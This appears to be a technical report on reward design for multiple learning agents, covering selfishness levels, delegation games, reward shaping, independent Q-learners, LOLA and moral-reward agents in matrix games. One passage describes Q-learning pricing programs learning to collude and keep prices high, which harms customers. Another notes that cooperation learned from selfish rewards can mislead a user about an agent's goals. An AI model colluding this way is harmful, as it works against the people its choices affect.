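Cooperating adds 2 to the reward whatever the other player does, so it is a dominant strategy and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. A yes-or-no reward for the largest total is 1 when both players get 3 and 0 otherwise, so mutual defection is also a weak equilibrium. Kwon and colleagues used yes-or-no rewards, which did no harm with a joint controller. Two independent learners with the same perfectly accurate labels would still have mutual defection as an equilibrium, which the user didn't want.

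### How much of the total does each player need?

The Prisoner's Dilemma requires less than the full sum. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) add a share α of all the players' total payoff *W* to each player's own payoff *p*, giving *p* + α*W*. A game's selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the largest total becomes an equilibrium, leaving aside randomised strategies.

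In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player at mutual cooperation gets 3 + 6α. By defecting, that player would get 4 + 4α. Cooperation is stable when

3 + 6α ≥ 4 + 4α, or α ≥ 1/2.

So the selfishness level is 1/2. A quicker way to get this is to divide the defector's gain by the loss in total payoff, which gives (4 − 3)/(6 − 4). Apt and Schäfer call this ratio the appeal factor of the deviation.

Adding half the total payoff to a player's own means counting their own payoff one and a half times and the other player's half a time. Each player has to give the other's payoff a third of the weight of their own, because defecting raises the defector's payoff by 1 and reduces the other player's by 3.

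A designer doesn't need extra money to achieve this. Apt and Schäfer show how to scale the new payoffs so that every cell keeps its original total. In this game, each player would keep half of their payoff and put the other half into a pot that the two share equally. The cells 3, 3 and 1, 1 stay as they are, while 4, 0 becomes 3, 1. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 3, the same as cooperating.

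At exactly 1/2, though, defecting against a defector also gives the same payoff as cooperating, so every cell is an equilibrium, including 1, 1. Any share above 1/2 makes cooperation strictly better.

Even a larger share won't always remove the bad outcome, because the definition requires only that *some* equilibrium has the largest total. Suppose mutual defection paid 2 each instead of 1. The selfishness level would still be 1/2, since its calculation doesn't use the payoffs for mutual defection. But a player who switched to cooperation alone would drop from 2 to 0 while the total stayed at 4, so no value of α would make the switch worthwhile. *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) gives the general condition for games in which an exploited cooperator gets 0. If mutual defection pays each player more than the gain from exploiting a cooperator, adding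 the threshold share turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable.

With the payoffs used here, Chicken has a selfishness level of 0, because 1, 3 has the largest total and is already an equilibrium. Yet no α makes mutual swerving (2, 2) an equilibrium, since a driver can gain a point by going straight without changing the total. In the version that Leibo and colleagues use, the same deviation gains the driver 1 but lowers the total by 1, so the level is 1. If the user intends mutual swerving, a low selfishness level therefore doesn't guarantee that this outcome is stable.

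The selfishness level also depends on how many people benefit from cooperation. If each cooperator gives up 1 so that every other player gains 3, two players need a share of 1/2, but ten need only 1/26 by Apt and Schäfer's formula. The level is infinite in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The payoffs always total zero, so adding any share of the total changes nothing.

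Roesch and colleagues also tried the idea on learning agents in two larger apple-harvesting games. They set α by hand, and a value of 100 noticeably raised the total reward, averaged over five runs. With α that large, an agent gives its own apples barely more weight than anyone else's, so the result is closer to a test of training on the total reward than of finding the smallest share that works.

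### Who can set the rewards?

All of these remedies require someone who can set both players' rewards. A company that trains both agents can do this, and a marketplace or regulator may be able to do something similar through fees and subsidies. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) studies an "incentive designer" of this kind, who adjusts the players' rewards to bring about better equilibria. A user who sends one agent to deal with someone else's agent can't set both rewards.

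Suppose the user controls Row in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and Column trains on its own payoff. Column will defect, so the payoffs to Row and Column will be (0, 4) if Row cooperates and (1, 1) if Row defects. The table shows what happens when only Row gets a reward that expresses the user's objective.

| Row's reward | Row's best reply | Outcome | Is the objective met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both payoffs | Cooperate | 0, 4 | No |
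| 1 if the payoffs are equal, else 0 | Defect | 1, 1 | Yes |
| The lower of the two payoffs | Defect | 1, 1 | No |
| 1 if the outcome is Pareto-optimal, else 0 | Cooperate | 0, 4 | Yes |

"Maximise total welfare" can be an instruction to one agent to make the total as large as possible given how the other player behaves, or a target for the whole outcome, here a total of 6. Row follows the instruction perfectly by cooperating, which raises the total from 2 to 4, but someone who controls only Row cannot bring the total to 6. If the user is the person who receives Row's payoff, they get nothing when the agent follows the instruction faithfully.

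The two "Yes" entries aren't very reassuring. Row satisfies equality by defecting, as a selfish agent would, and Pareto-optimality by letting Column exploit it. In a repeated game, Row would have more influence because it could respond to Column's defection in later rounds.

### Delegation games

In the delegation games of Sourbut and colleagues, each user is a principal and that user's machine is an agent. Both have payoffs for every outcome, so there are two tables over the same cells, one for the agents and one for the principals. Four measures, each running from 0 to 1, describe what can go wrong:

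| | Each agent | The agents together |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | How well do the agent's preferences match its principal's? | How well do the agents' preferences match one another's? |
| Capability | How close does the agent come to its best reply? | How much welfare do the agents gain beyond what self-interested play guarantees? |

To measure individual alignment, Sourbut and colleagues first rescale both sets of payoffs, because multiplying all of someone's payoffs by ten doesn't change what they prefer. They then convert the distance between the two sets into a score from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. Individual capability places an agent's payoff on a scale from 0, for its worst reply, to 1, for its best. Collective alignment compares each agent's preferences with those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the agents' total payoff, and gives more weight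 to agents with stronger preferences.

Collective capability is harder to define. It measures how far the agents get towards the largest possible welfare, starting from the worst equilibrium after allowing for their individual mistakes. The definition leaves the method open, so they might make binding commitments, talk to each other or follow a norm. A joint controller that picks the best cell has solved this problem by construction.

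Their example of two self-driving cars shows why the measures need to be separate. The cars' own payoffs lead both to take the motorway. In the version with separate payoffs for the passengers, the first passenger prefers the beach road. The first car's individual alignment is only 1/3, while the second car's is 5/6. With both cars on the motorway, the passengers get 2 and 3. If the first car alone adopted its passenger's preferences, it would take the beach road and the passengers would get 4 and 6, the largest total available.

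In other games, obedience fixes nothing. Sourbut and colleagues prove their lemma about arbitrarily large losses, which assumes perfect individual alignment and capability, with a Prisoner's Dilemma. For a small positive number *x*, it can be written like this:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1 − *x*/2, 1 − *x*/2 | 0, 1 |
| Row defects | 1, 0 | *x*/2, *x*/2 |

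Defecting always gains a player *x*/2, so a capable agent that shares its principal's preferences defects. When every agent does this, average welfare is *x*/2, when it could have been 1 − *x*/2. The loss is 1 − *x*, on a scale where 0 is each player's worst payoff and 1 is each player's best. If *x* = 0.1, each agent defects to gain 0.05, and average welfare is 0.9 lower than it could have been. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, the loss is 0.5 on the same scale.

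This game is one of the easiest to repair, despite its large loss. With *x* = 0.1, defecting against a cooperator gains 0.05 and reduces the total by 0.9, so the selfishness level is about 0.056. As *x* shrinks, the loss approaches its maximum and the share of the total needed to prevent it approaches zero. Apt and Schäfer prove a similar result in general: a game's selfishness level does not indicate how much worse its best equilibrium is than the best possible outcome. The lemma is therefore alarming because no one has the power to change both rewards, even slightly.

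Similar preferences aren't enough either. Sourbut and colleagues show this with the Traveller's Dilemma, in which two travellers each name a price for lost luggage. The airline pays both the lower price, adding a small bonus for whoever named it and deducting a small penalty from the other. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, and the only equilibrium is for both to name the lowest price allowed. The agents' preferences become almost identical as the number of possible prices grows, because the bonus becomes trivial compared with the sums at stake, but the loss still approaches its maximum.

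Perfect scores on individual alignment and both kinds of capability guarantee a Pareto-optimal outcome, but not the largest total payoff for the principals. If one agent represents its principal's preferences with numbers ten times as large as another agent's, the agents' total will favour that principal, even though each agent ranks outcomes as its principal does. A designer who asks agents to maximise their combined reward has to make the scales comparable first.

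Sourbut and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the principals' loss. The limit adds up the effects of misaligned agents, individual mistakes and lack of cooperation, plus a remainder for mismatched scales. To check it, they varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each and recorded the principals' average welfare. Welfare rose with every measure. The researchers judged alignment more important than capability in these games, which are small enough to make coordination easy. Low collective alignment also limited how much welfare the principals could achieve.

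Further runs used games with 10, 100 and 1,000 outcomes, ten games per step, and held the other measures at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The effects went in the same direction, though the theoretical limit was looser in larger games and when the other measures were low. In another test, the researchers tried to estimate the measures from observed outcomes and payoffs, using 100 random games at each of several sizes up to 10,000 outcomes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. To judge how well an agent plays, you have to know what better or worse play would have achieved, and an agent of fixed ability may never show this.

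These experiments check the theory's consistency more than they test agents, because no agent learned anything. The program selected the outcomes whose welfare fitted the chosen capability scores and averaged over them, so part of the rise with collective capability was built in. It also included only outcomes without randomisation. The lemma is stronger evidence that obedient agents can leave their users badly off, because a single counterexample is enough to prove it.

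### Help that leaves the equilibria alone

Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, for instance by paying a robot a little for each step towards its goal. This is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong if the agent finds a way to collect the extra reward without reaching the goal. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem. The designer gives every state *s* of the environment a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and pays a bonus for each move from *s* to *s′*:

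*F*(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. An agent that moves to a state with a higher potential gets a bonus, but gives it back if it returns.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that such bonuses leave the Nash equilibria unchanged, whether one agent receives them or all do. They proved this by adding up the bonuses along any course of play. The potential added at each step is subtracted at the next, which leaves only −Φ(*s*₀), the negative of the starting state's potential. The bonuses therefore shift an agent's total reward by the same constant whatever anyone does, so they don't affect whether it can gain by changing its strategy.

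The researchers tested this on a small game with two learning agents. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe branch with a reward of 9 or to a branch where the agents get 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they don't. The safe branch and both ways of matching are equilibria. They ran each version for 100,000 episodes and repeated it 100 times.

| Extra reward | Where the agents ended up |
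|---|---|
| None | Matching in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favours matching | Matching in 100% |
| Potential that favours mismatching | The safe branch, with matching in 0% |
| Large bonus for mismatching, not potential-based | Mismatching |

The agents lost a point because of the misleading potential, but it couldn't make them settle on a mismatch, because mismatching isn't an equilibrium. The bonus in the last row changed the equilibria, so it could make them settle on one. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that the potential-based form is also necessary for a general guarantee that the equilibria stay the same. If a state-based bonus lacks this form, there may be a game in which it changes them.

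This guarantee doesn't help a user who wants to remove a bad equilibrium. Potential-based shaping can't make mutual cooperation stable in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and it can't remove the crash from Chicken when both drivers are rewarded for equality. In a one-shot matrix game, the bonus adds the same number to every cell, because there is one starting state, the game ends after one move, and the final state must have a potential of zero. The bonus therefore doesn't change the agents' incentives. *Coordinating the Crowd* points out that a fixed potential may also steer agents to a less desirable equilibrium, and proposes that the incentive designer choose the bonus with the final outcome in mind.

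More recently, *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves the guarantee again for its own bonuses. *ARMS* (2026) has a related theorem that, in deterministic environments, a new reward keeps the same equilibria if it preserves each agent's ordering of outcomes. In a matrix game, the ordering determines which cells are equilibria, but not how often players choose each action in a mixed equilibrium. If the reward in Chicken for going straight against a swerving driver were 10 instead of 3, every driver would still rank the four cells the same way, but in the mixed equilibrium they would swerve one time in nine instead of one time in two.

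Shaping is more useful when a good equilibrium already exists and the agents might miss it. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has such equilibria because players can make cooperation depend on past moves. Devlin and Kudenko cite an earlier experiment on that game in which one agent with a shaped reward led an unshaped partner to an outcome with a higher average reward.

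## Which outcome do agents reach when each learns for itself?

Suppose both drivers in Chicken get the yes-or-no reward for Rawlsian fairness, which is 1 if both swerve and 0 otherwise. The reward matches the objective, and mutual swerving is an equilibrium, but two independent learners can still crash into each other for a long time before both learn to swerve.

### Two learners in Chicken, step by step

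Each driver applies the Q-learning update from earlier to its own two actions. The learning rate α is 0.5, so each update moves the estimate halfway towards the reward. Both drivers start with an estimate of 0 for swerving and 0.2 for going straight, so they go straight unless they explore.

| Step | What happens | Reward | Row's estimates (swerve, straight) | Column's estimates (swerve, straight) |
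|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0, 0.2 | 0, 0.2 |
| 1 | Both go straight | 0 | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.1 |
| 2 | Row explores and swerves alone | 0 | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.05 |
| 3 | Both explore and swerve | 1 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.05 |
| 4 | Both swerve | 1 | 0.75, 0.1 | 0.75, 0.05 |
| 5 | Column explores and goes straight | 0 | 0.375, 0.1 | 0.75, 0.025 |

Row learns nothing useful at step 2, because being the only one to swerve gives the same payoff as crashing. After step 3, both drivers prefer to swerve, and an occasional slip does little harm. Column would have to go straight three consecutive times, including step 5, before Row went straight again.

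Nearly all the waiting is for step 3. Suppose each driver explores on 10% of steps by picking one of its two actions at random. Each swerves with probability 0.05, so both swerve with probability 0.0025, or once in 400 steps on average. A joint controller that explores equally often picks among four cells, so it picks the rewarded one with probability 0.025, or once in 40 steps. Kwon and colleagues trained their joint controller for 500 steps. Over 500 steps, two independent learners with these settings would have a 29% chance of never seeing a reward, compared with about three in a million for the joint controller.

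Both drivers would learn to swerve sooner if each were rewarded with the lower of the two payoffs. A driver who swerves alone would then earn 1, so one driver can learn to swerve even while the other does not. Once that driver swerves regularly, the other soon learns that swerving as well earns 2.

### A moving target

When a single agent uses Q-learning, its estimates are guaranteed to converge to the true values if it keeps trying every action and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace. This guarantee assumes that the true values stay fixed, but they change when a second agent is also learning.

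In the Stag Hunt with the payoffs used earlier, if the partner hunts stag 70% of the time, stag earns 2.8 on average and hare 2.4. If the partner's rate falls to 30%, stag earns 1.2 and hare 1.6. The hunter's estimates are then out of date, and as the hunter corrects them and changes its behaviour, the partner's estimates go out of date too. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* accepts the usual practice of treating other agents as part of the environment when those agents have stopped learning, but not during a training run in which all the agents are changing.

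Agents that learn independently sometimes never settle on an outcome. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a grid game in which independent Q-learners converged in 20% of trials. Nash-Q, in which each agent also estimates the other's values and assumes that both will play an equilibrium, converged in every trial. According to the survey, no multi-agent Q-learning algorithm both converges and plays rationally in every kind of game.

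Bowling and Veloso proved in 2002 that, in games with two players and two actions, an idealised learner that adjusts slowly while winning and quickly while losing always converges to a Nash equilibrium. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so agents that converge this way on their own payoffs will not reach the largest total, even if that is what the user wanted.

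### How risk decides between equilibria

The Stag Hunt has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and which of them two learners reach depends partly on what happens when they fail to coordinate. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, explain this with a simple model. Each hunter has a belief *p*, the probability that the partner will hunt stag. It picks the better action given that belief, watches what the partner does and adjusts *p* accordingly. With the payoffs used earlier, stag is better when

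4*p* > 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/2.

If both hunters' beliefs start above 1/2, both hunt stag, which raises both beliefs further. If both beliefs start below 1/2, the hunters move towards hunting hare. If the beliefs start on opposite sides of 1/2, the outcome depends on whose belief crosses 1/2 first.

In Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiment, each player gets 2 if both hunt, 1 for foraging whatever the partner does, and *g*, which they varied, for hunting alone. Hunting is the better choice only if the partner hunts with probability above (1 − *g*)/(2 − *g*). This threshold is 1/2 when *g* is 0 and 6/7, or about 86%, when *g* is −5. At either value, both players hunting is an equilibrium and the best outcome for each.

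Game theorists call foraging the risk-dominant equilibrium when this threshold is above 1/2, because more than half of the possible beliefs lead to it. (A footnote in the paper reverses this condition.) Learners that keep exploring tend to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when both would prefer the other one.

The same thing happens when both agents receive the same reward and so have no conflict of interest. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, ran some of the early experiments on this, comparing independent learners with "joint action learners", which also observe the partner's action and keep an estimate for every cell. A joint action learner still picks only its own action, so it isn't a joint controller.

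In an easy game, where the agents got 10 for matching and 0 for not matching, independent learners and joint action learners both coordinated within about 50 rounds. The joint action learners' extra information helped less than one might expect, because even a learner that knows a cell is worth 10 still values each action by averaging over what it expects its partner to do. An independent learner's estimate is roughly the same average.

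Their "penalty game", in which each agent has three actions, was harder. The agents get 10 if both choose the first or both choose the third, 2 if both choose the second, and a penalty *k* if one chooses the first and the other the third. Every other combination pays 0. Early in training the partner's choices are close to random, so the first and third actions earn (10 + *k*)/3 on average and the second earns 2/3. The second action therefore looks best when *k* is below −8. With a penalty of −100, the agents were almost certain to settle on the second action and get 2.

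In the "climbing game", the agents move through several cells before they stop:

| Shared reward | B's first action | B's second action | B's third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first action | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| A's second action | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| A's third action | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Against a random partner, each agent does best on average with its third action, so they start with a payoff of 5. While A keeps playing its third action, B discovers that its own second action raises the payoff to 6. A then discovers that switching to its second action raises it to 7. They stop there because reaching 11 would require both to switch to their first action at once, and if only one switches, both lose 30 points. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the term relative overgeneralisation for this kind of failure, in which agents avoid an action because it does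 poorly on average against arbitrary partners, even though it does well with the right one.

Claus and Boutilier also proved that in games with a shared reward, both types of learner almost surely end up at an equilibrium if their exploration fades in the right way. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this equilibrium is the best one. It may also be of little use in practice, because each later change in behavior takes longer as exploration fades.

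One remedy is optimism, where an agent judges an action by its best possible outcome. Agents that used only this rule did badly in the penalty game, because the first and third actions can both yield 10 and an optimist cannot tell which one its partner will choose. Optimistic agents that also considered how likely their partner was to choose the matching action reached 10 every time in Claus and Boutilier's small trial.

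Researchers still use these games. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) repeats each game for 25 rounds, so perfect play earns 275 in the climbing game and 250 in the penalty game. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that an optimistic learner earned the maximum in both. Three other learners earned between 150 and 175 in the climbing game. In the penalty game, they earned 250 when there was no penalty, but only 50 when the penalty was −25 or worse. The climbing game was still hard enough for *QSIM* (2026) to use it as a test.

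### One prosocial agent can be enough

Optimism changes how an agent learns from its reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer changed the reward itself, by giving a weight *w* to the partner's payoff:

reward = (1 − *w*) × own payoff + *w* × partner's payoff

A selfish agent has *w* = 0, and an agent with *w* = 1/2 cares about both players equally.

In the Stag Hunt used earlier, a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0 and the partner gets 3, so the hunter's reward is 3*w*. If both hunt hare, the reward is 1. So with any *w* above 1/3, hunting stag is better even if the partner hunts hare. This hunter always hunts stag, and a selfish partner learns to do the same, which gets it 4 instead of 3.

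A user who controls only one agent is in a much better position in the Stag Hunt than a lone cooperator is in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Row cooperated and got 0 while Column got 4. Both players in the Stag Hunt rank the equilibria the same way, so the user's agent can pull the other towards the better equilibrium. Even a user who cares only about their own payoff may do best to train an agent that also values the other player's. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in any game of this type, if either agent puts enough weight on the other's payoff, the learners can settle only on hunting together.

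The weight required depends on the payoffs. In the experimental game, only complete selflessness makes hunting the better choice against every partner. But when *g* is −5, equal weights halve how likely the partner must be to hunt before hunting is the better choice, from 6/7 to 3/7. This fits the training results, in which making one agent prosocial led to joint hunting more often, though not every time, and worked almost as well as making both prosocial.

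Larger groups were less responsive to prosocial agents. Making one of five agents prosocial had a large effect when it was at the center of a star-shaped network, but little effect when all five played with one another. In a game where the lowest individual effort limits a project's success, the group coordinated poorly even with five prosocial agents.

### Tit-for-tat, and why learners miss it

Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma can make cooperation worthwhile without changing the reward. The best-known strategy for this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

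The discount factor γ is the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It has the same role as the probability of another round in the GRIM calculation. Always defecting earns the same against tit-for-tat as against GRIM, so always cooperating is again better than always defecting when γ > 1/3.

A player can also exploit tit-for-tat by alternating between defecting and cooperating, because tit-for-tat cooperates again after the other player does. This earns 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, for a discounted total of 4/(1 − γ²). Always cooperating earns 3(1 + γ)/(1 − γ²), which is larger when 3(1 + γ) > 4. The threshold is again γ > 1/3, so neither plan beats cooperating for a player who is patient enough.

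But neither agent plays tit-for-tat at the start of training. An untrained partner acts more or less at random, and defecting earns an extra point every round against a partner whose moves don't depend on one's own. Each agent therefore comes to defect more often before the other has learned to reciprocate.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that "naive" learners, which improve their own payoff as if the other agent's strategy were fixed, defected almost all the time in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs were −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 for the defector and −3 for the cooperator when only one player defected. Each agent had five adjustable probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The naive learners averaged −1.98 per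 round over 50 runs. Impatience doesn't explain this result, because cooperation can be sustained in this game with a discount factor of 1/2 or more, and the experiment used 0.96.

Their alternative, LOLA, takes the other agent's learning into account. Write θ¹ and θ² for the two agents' adjustable numbers and *V*¹ for the first agent's expected total payoff. A naive learner adjusts θ¹ to increase *V*¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA learner adjusts it to increase

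*V*¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²),

where Δθ² is the next step that the other agent would take to increase its own payoff. That step depends on θ¹. If the first agent cooperates only after cooperation, the other agent's next step will be towards cooperating more, which benefits the first. LOLA's update includes this effect, while a naive learner's leaves it out.

Two LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a measured probability of 81.0%, compared with 20.8% for naive learners. (The 20.8% can't mean that a fifth of naive pairs cooperated, since their average payoff was too close to −2.) In a separate comparison, Foerster and colleagues also paired the two types:

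| Pair | Average payoffs per round |
|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99, −1.99 |
| Naive and LOLA | −1.54, −1.28 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04, −1.04 |

An agent does better as a LOLA learner whichever type of learner its partner is. A more elaborate agent that assumed its opponent used LOLA gained nothing from the assumption, averaging −1.17 against a LOLA learner.

LOLA agents train only on their own payoffs, so their cooperation is not evidence that they pursue total welfare, though a user who saw only the final outcome could easily think it was.

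The best results also relied on agents being able to calculate their expected payoffs exactly and read each other's parameters. When they had to estimate the payoffs from sampled games, the tit-for-tat figure fell to 66.4%. LOLA also assumes a naive opponent, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes each agent as behaving as though it could shape the other without having to adapt in return. COLA tries to remove this inconsistency, and *LOQA* (2024) describes another successor that blends LOLA with a more stable rule.

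### A proof that simple Q-learners can cooperate

Ordinary Q-learners sometimes learn to cooperate without any model of their opponent. Economists had already noticed this in simulated markets, where cooperation means that pricing programs keep prices high together. Most people wouldn't want that kind of cooperation, because the sellers' payoff table leaves out the customers who pay those prices. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023; final version 2025) proves that Q-learners can learn to cooperate and gives conditions under which they do.

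Their agents remember only the previous round. They learn a strategy called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players did the same thing last round and defects otherwise. Players must be a little more patient to sustain cooperation with Pavlov than with tit-for-tat. With this report's payoffs, a player who defects once against Pavlov gets 4 and then 1 before cooperation resumes, instead of 3 and 3, so cooperating is better when γ is above 1/2.

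The proof follows the agents' estimates as they change. In a repeated game, the Q-learning update adds the discounted value of the best action in the next round to the reward. Take γ = 0.6. Mutual defection for ever is then worth 1/0.4 = 2.5, and mutual cooperation is worth 7.5. Suppose the agents start with these estimates:

| Previous round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
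| Both defected | 3 | 3.5 |
| Both cooperated | 5 | 6 |

Defecting looks better in both rows, so the agents begin by defecting. If they never explore, this is what happens next:

1. They get 1 every round, and the estimate for defecting after mutual defection sinks from 3.5 towards 2.5. When it drops below 3, they try cooperating.
2. They now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation sinks from 6 towards 4.375. When it drops below 5, they stop defecting.
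3. They cooperate every round, and the estimate for doing so rises from 5 towards 7.5. Nothing makes them change again.

The agents stop defecting because their initial estimates for cooperating are optimistic enough that they try it once their estimates for defecting have fallen. If the 3 in the table were a 2, the estimate for defecting would never fall below it, and the agents would defect forever.

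Bertrand and colleagues extend the result to agents that explore. If exploration and the learning rate are small enough, the agents reach a cooperative policy with probability as close to 1 as one likes. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, agents that explored little usually learned to cooperate, but agents that explored 20% of the time never did.

The biggest assumption is self-play. Both players use the same table of estimates, so without exploration they always make the same choice. The cells 4, 0 and 0, 4 never occur, and the learner is in effect choosing between 3, 3 and 1, 1. This is much closer to a joint controller's problem than to that of two independent learners. The researchers acknowledge that their proof depends on self-play, though they cite simulations in which separate learners also play Pavlov most of the time.

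Starting estimates matter outside self-play too. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion; Q-learning, Gradient Learning, and the Folk Theorem* (2024) proves that if Q-learners start close enough to the estimates for a suitable equilibrium of a repeated game, and learn slowly enough, they will probably keep playing that equilibrium. A repeated game can have many such equilibria, some good and some bad. Two users could therefore specify the same reward and get different outcomes because their agents started with different estimates, which neither user had checked.

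### Learners with moral rewards

So far most of the agents have trained on their own payoffs or on a reward they share. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent its own idea of what is right and paired the different types with one another. Besides a selfish agent, there were five:

- The utilitarian agent's reward is the sum of both payoffs.
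- The deontological agent loses 5 if it defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise gets 0.
- The equality agent gets 1 when the payoffs are equal and less the further apart they are.
- The kindness agent gets 5 whenever it cooperates.
- The mixed agent combines the rewards for equality and kindness, with equal weights.

Every pair of agents played 10,000 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a version of Chicken and a Stag Hunt. The agents were independent Q-learners that observed the previous round. They began by acting at random and gradually stopped exploring. The researchers repeated each pairing 100 times and recorded what the agents were doing at the end.

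| Pairing | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed | 100% mutual cooperation | 100% mutual cooperation | 100% mutual cooperation |
| Selfish with one of those four | Selfish agent exploits the other in 100% | Over 40% mutual cooperation | Over 55% mutual cooperation |
| Selfish with selfish | 100% mutual defection | 21% mutual cooperation | 36% mutual defection |
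| Equality with selfish | 100% mutual defection | 34% mutual cooperation | 45% mutual cooperation |
| Equality with equality | 50% mutual defection | 40% mutual defection | 48% mutual defection |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained with four of the moral rewards cooperated fully with one another, but a selfish partner could exploit them. The utilitarian agent keeps cooperating because cooperation raises the total payoff whatever the partner does. The kindness agent keeps cooperating because its reward does not depend on what the partner does.

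The deontological agent's rule is supposed to depend on what its partner did, but after a partner defects, the agent's reward is 0 whether it cooperates or defects. All its estimates started at 0, so the two actions stay tied. The agent still cooperated with defectors, probably because of how the program breaks ties. A designer reading the reward could reasonably have expected it to defect in return.

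The equality agent avoided being exploited by selfish partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma by defecting against them. But it also exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs, and two equality agents ended up defecting against each other half of the time. Tennant and colleagues attribute this poor record to unfinished learning, because the agent slowly became fully cooperative in longer runs. They may be right, but mutual defection gives this agent the same reward of 1 as mutual cooperation, so it has little incentive to switch. By the end of the 10,000 rounds, the equality agent had produced less equality than the agents trained for total welfare or kindness.

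Selfish pairs never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though they remembered the last round and had a discount factor of 0.9. Mutual defection gives each player 2 in this version instead of 1, which raises the discount factor needed to make cooperating with a tit-for-tat player worthwhile to 1/2, still below 0.9. But a player who defects once against Pavlov gets 4 and then 2 instead of 3 and 3, which is better at any discount factor below 1, so Pavlov, the strategy that Bertrand and colleagues' agents learned, was not stable in this game. Tennant and colleagues also used separate learners, more exploration, and initial estimates of 0, far below the 20 that even permanent mutual defection is worth in their game. Any of these differences could have made other forms of cooperation harder to find.

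Fixed pairing is also hard on a cooperative agent, because the agent can't leave its partner. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) let agents in a mixed population choose partners for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Some types of moral agent steered selfish ones towards cooperating more.

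## Can the right reward be learned from examples, preferences or observed play?

Kwon and colleagues could name each objective in the matrix games with a phrase such as "total welfare", but they assumed that the user couldn't do this for their Ultimatum Game. In that game, a Proposer offers to split a sum of money with a Responder. Both get their shares if the Responder accepts, and nothing if the Responder refuses. People often refuse offers they find unfair, even though accepting any positive offer would earn them more money, and they differ in how low an offer they will accept.

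### Ten examples, or one with a reason

Kwon and colleagues invented five users, each with a hidden rule for the Responder. One user refuses any share below 30%, and another any share below 60%. A third refuses unfair offers below $10, a fourth refuses unfair offers below $100, and the fifth refuses everything except an equal split. Each example contained a proposed split, the Responder's action and a label for whether the user wanted that action. GPT-3 then judged 50 new proposals, and an agent learned to accept or refuse using those judgements as its reward. For comparison, they also trained a small neural network on the same examples.

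With ten examples, the two methods did about equally well. A rule like "refuse anything below 30%" has a single cut-off, and ten random offers are enough to locate it roughly. If every offer from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the gap between the highest refused offer and the lowest accepted one averages about 18 percentage points. After a single example, such as a refused offer of 20%, the cut-off could still be anywhere above 20%.

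The researchers therefore added a short explanation to the single example. The network took only numbers as input, so only GPT-3 could use the explanation, and only GPT-3 stayed accurate. Removing the explanation lowered GPT-3's labelling accuracy by about 32 points on average and the agents' accuracy by about 29.

GPT-3's labelling accuracy averaged 0.91 overall, compared with 0.67 for the network. The paper doesn't specify whether these averages include the ten-example runs. Either way, GPT-3's advantage came mostly from the explanation, and a user who can explain why one offer is unacceptable has come close to stating the rule. The experiment had only one learner, since the proposals were random. A Proposer that learned might have raised its offers after a few refusals.

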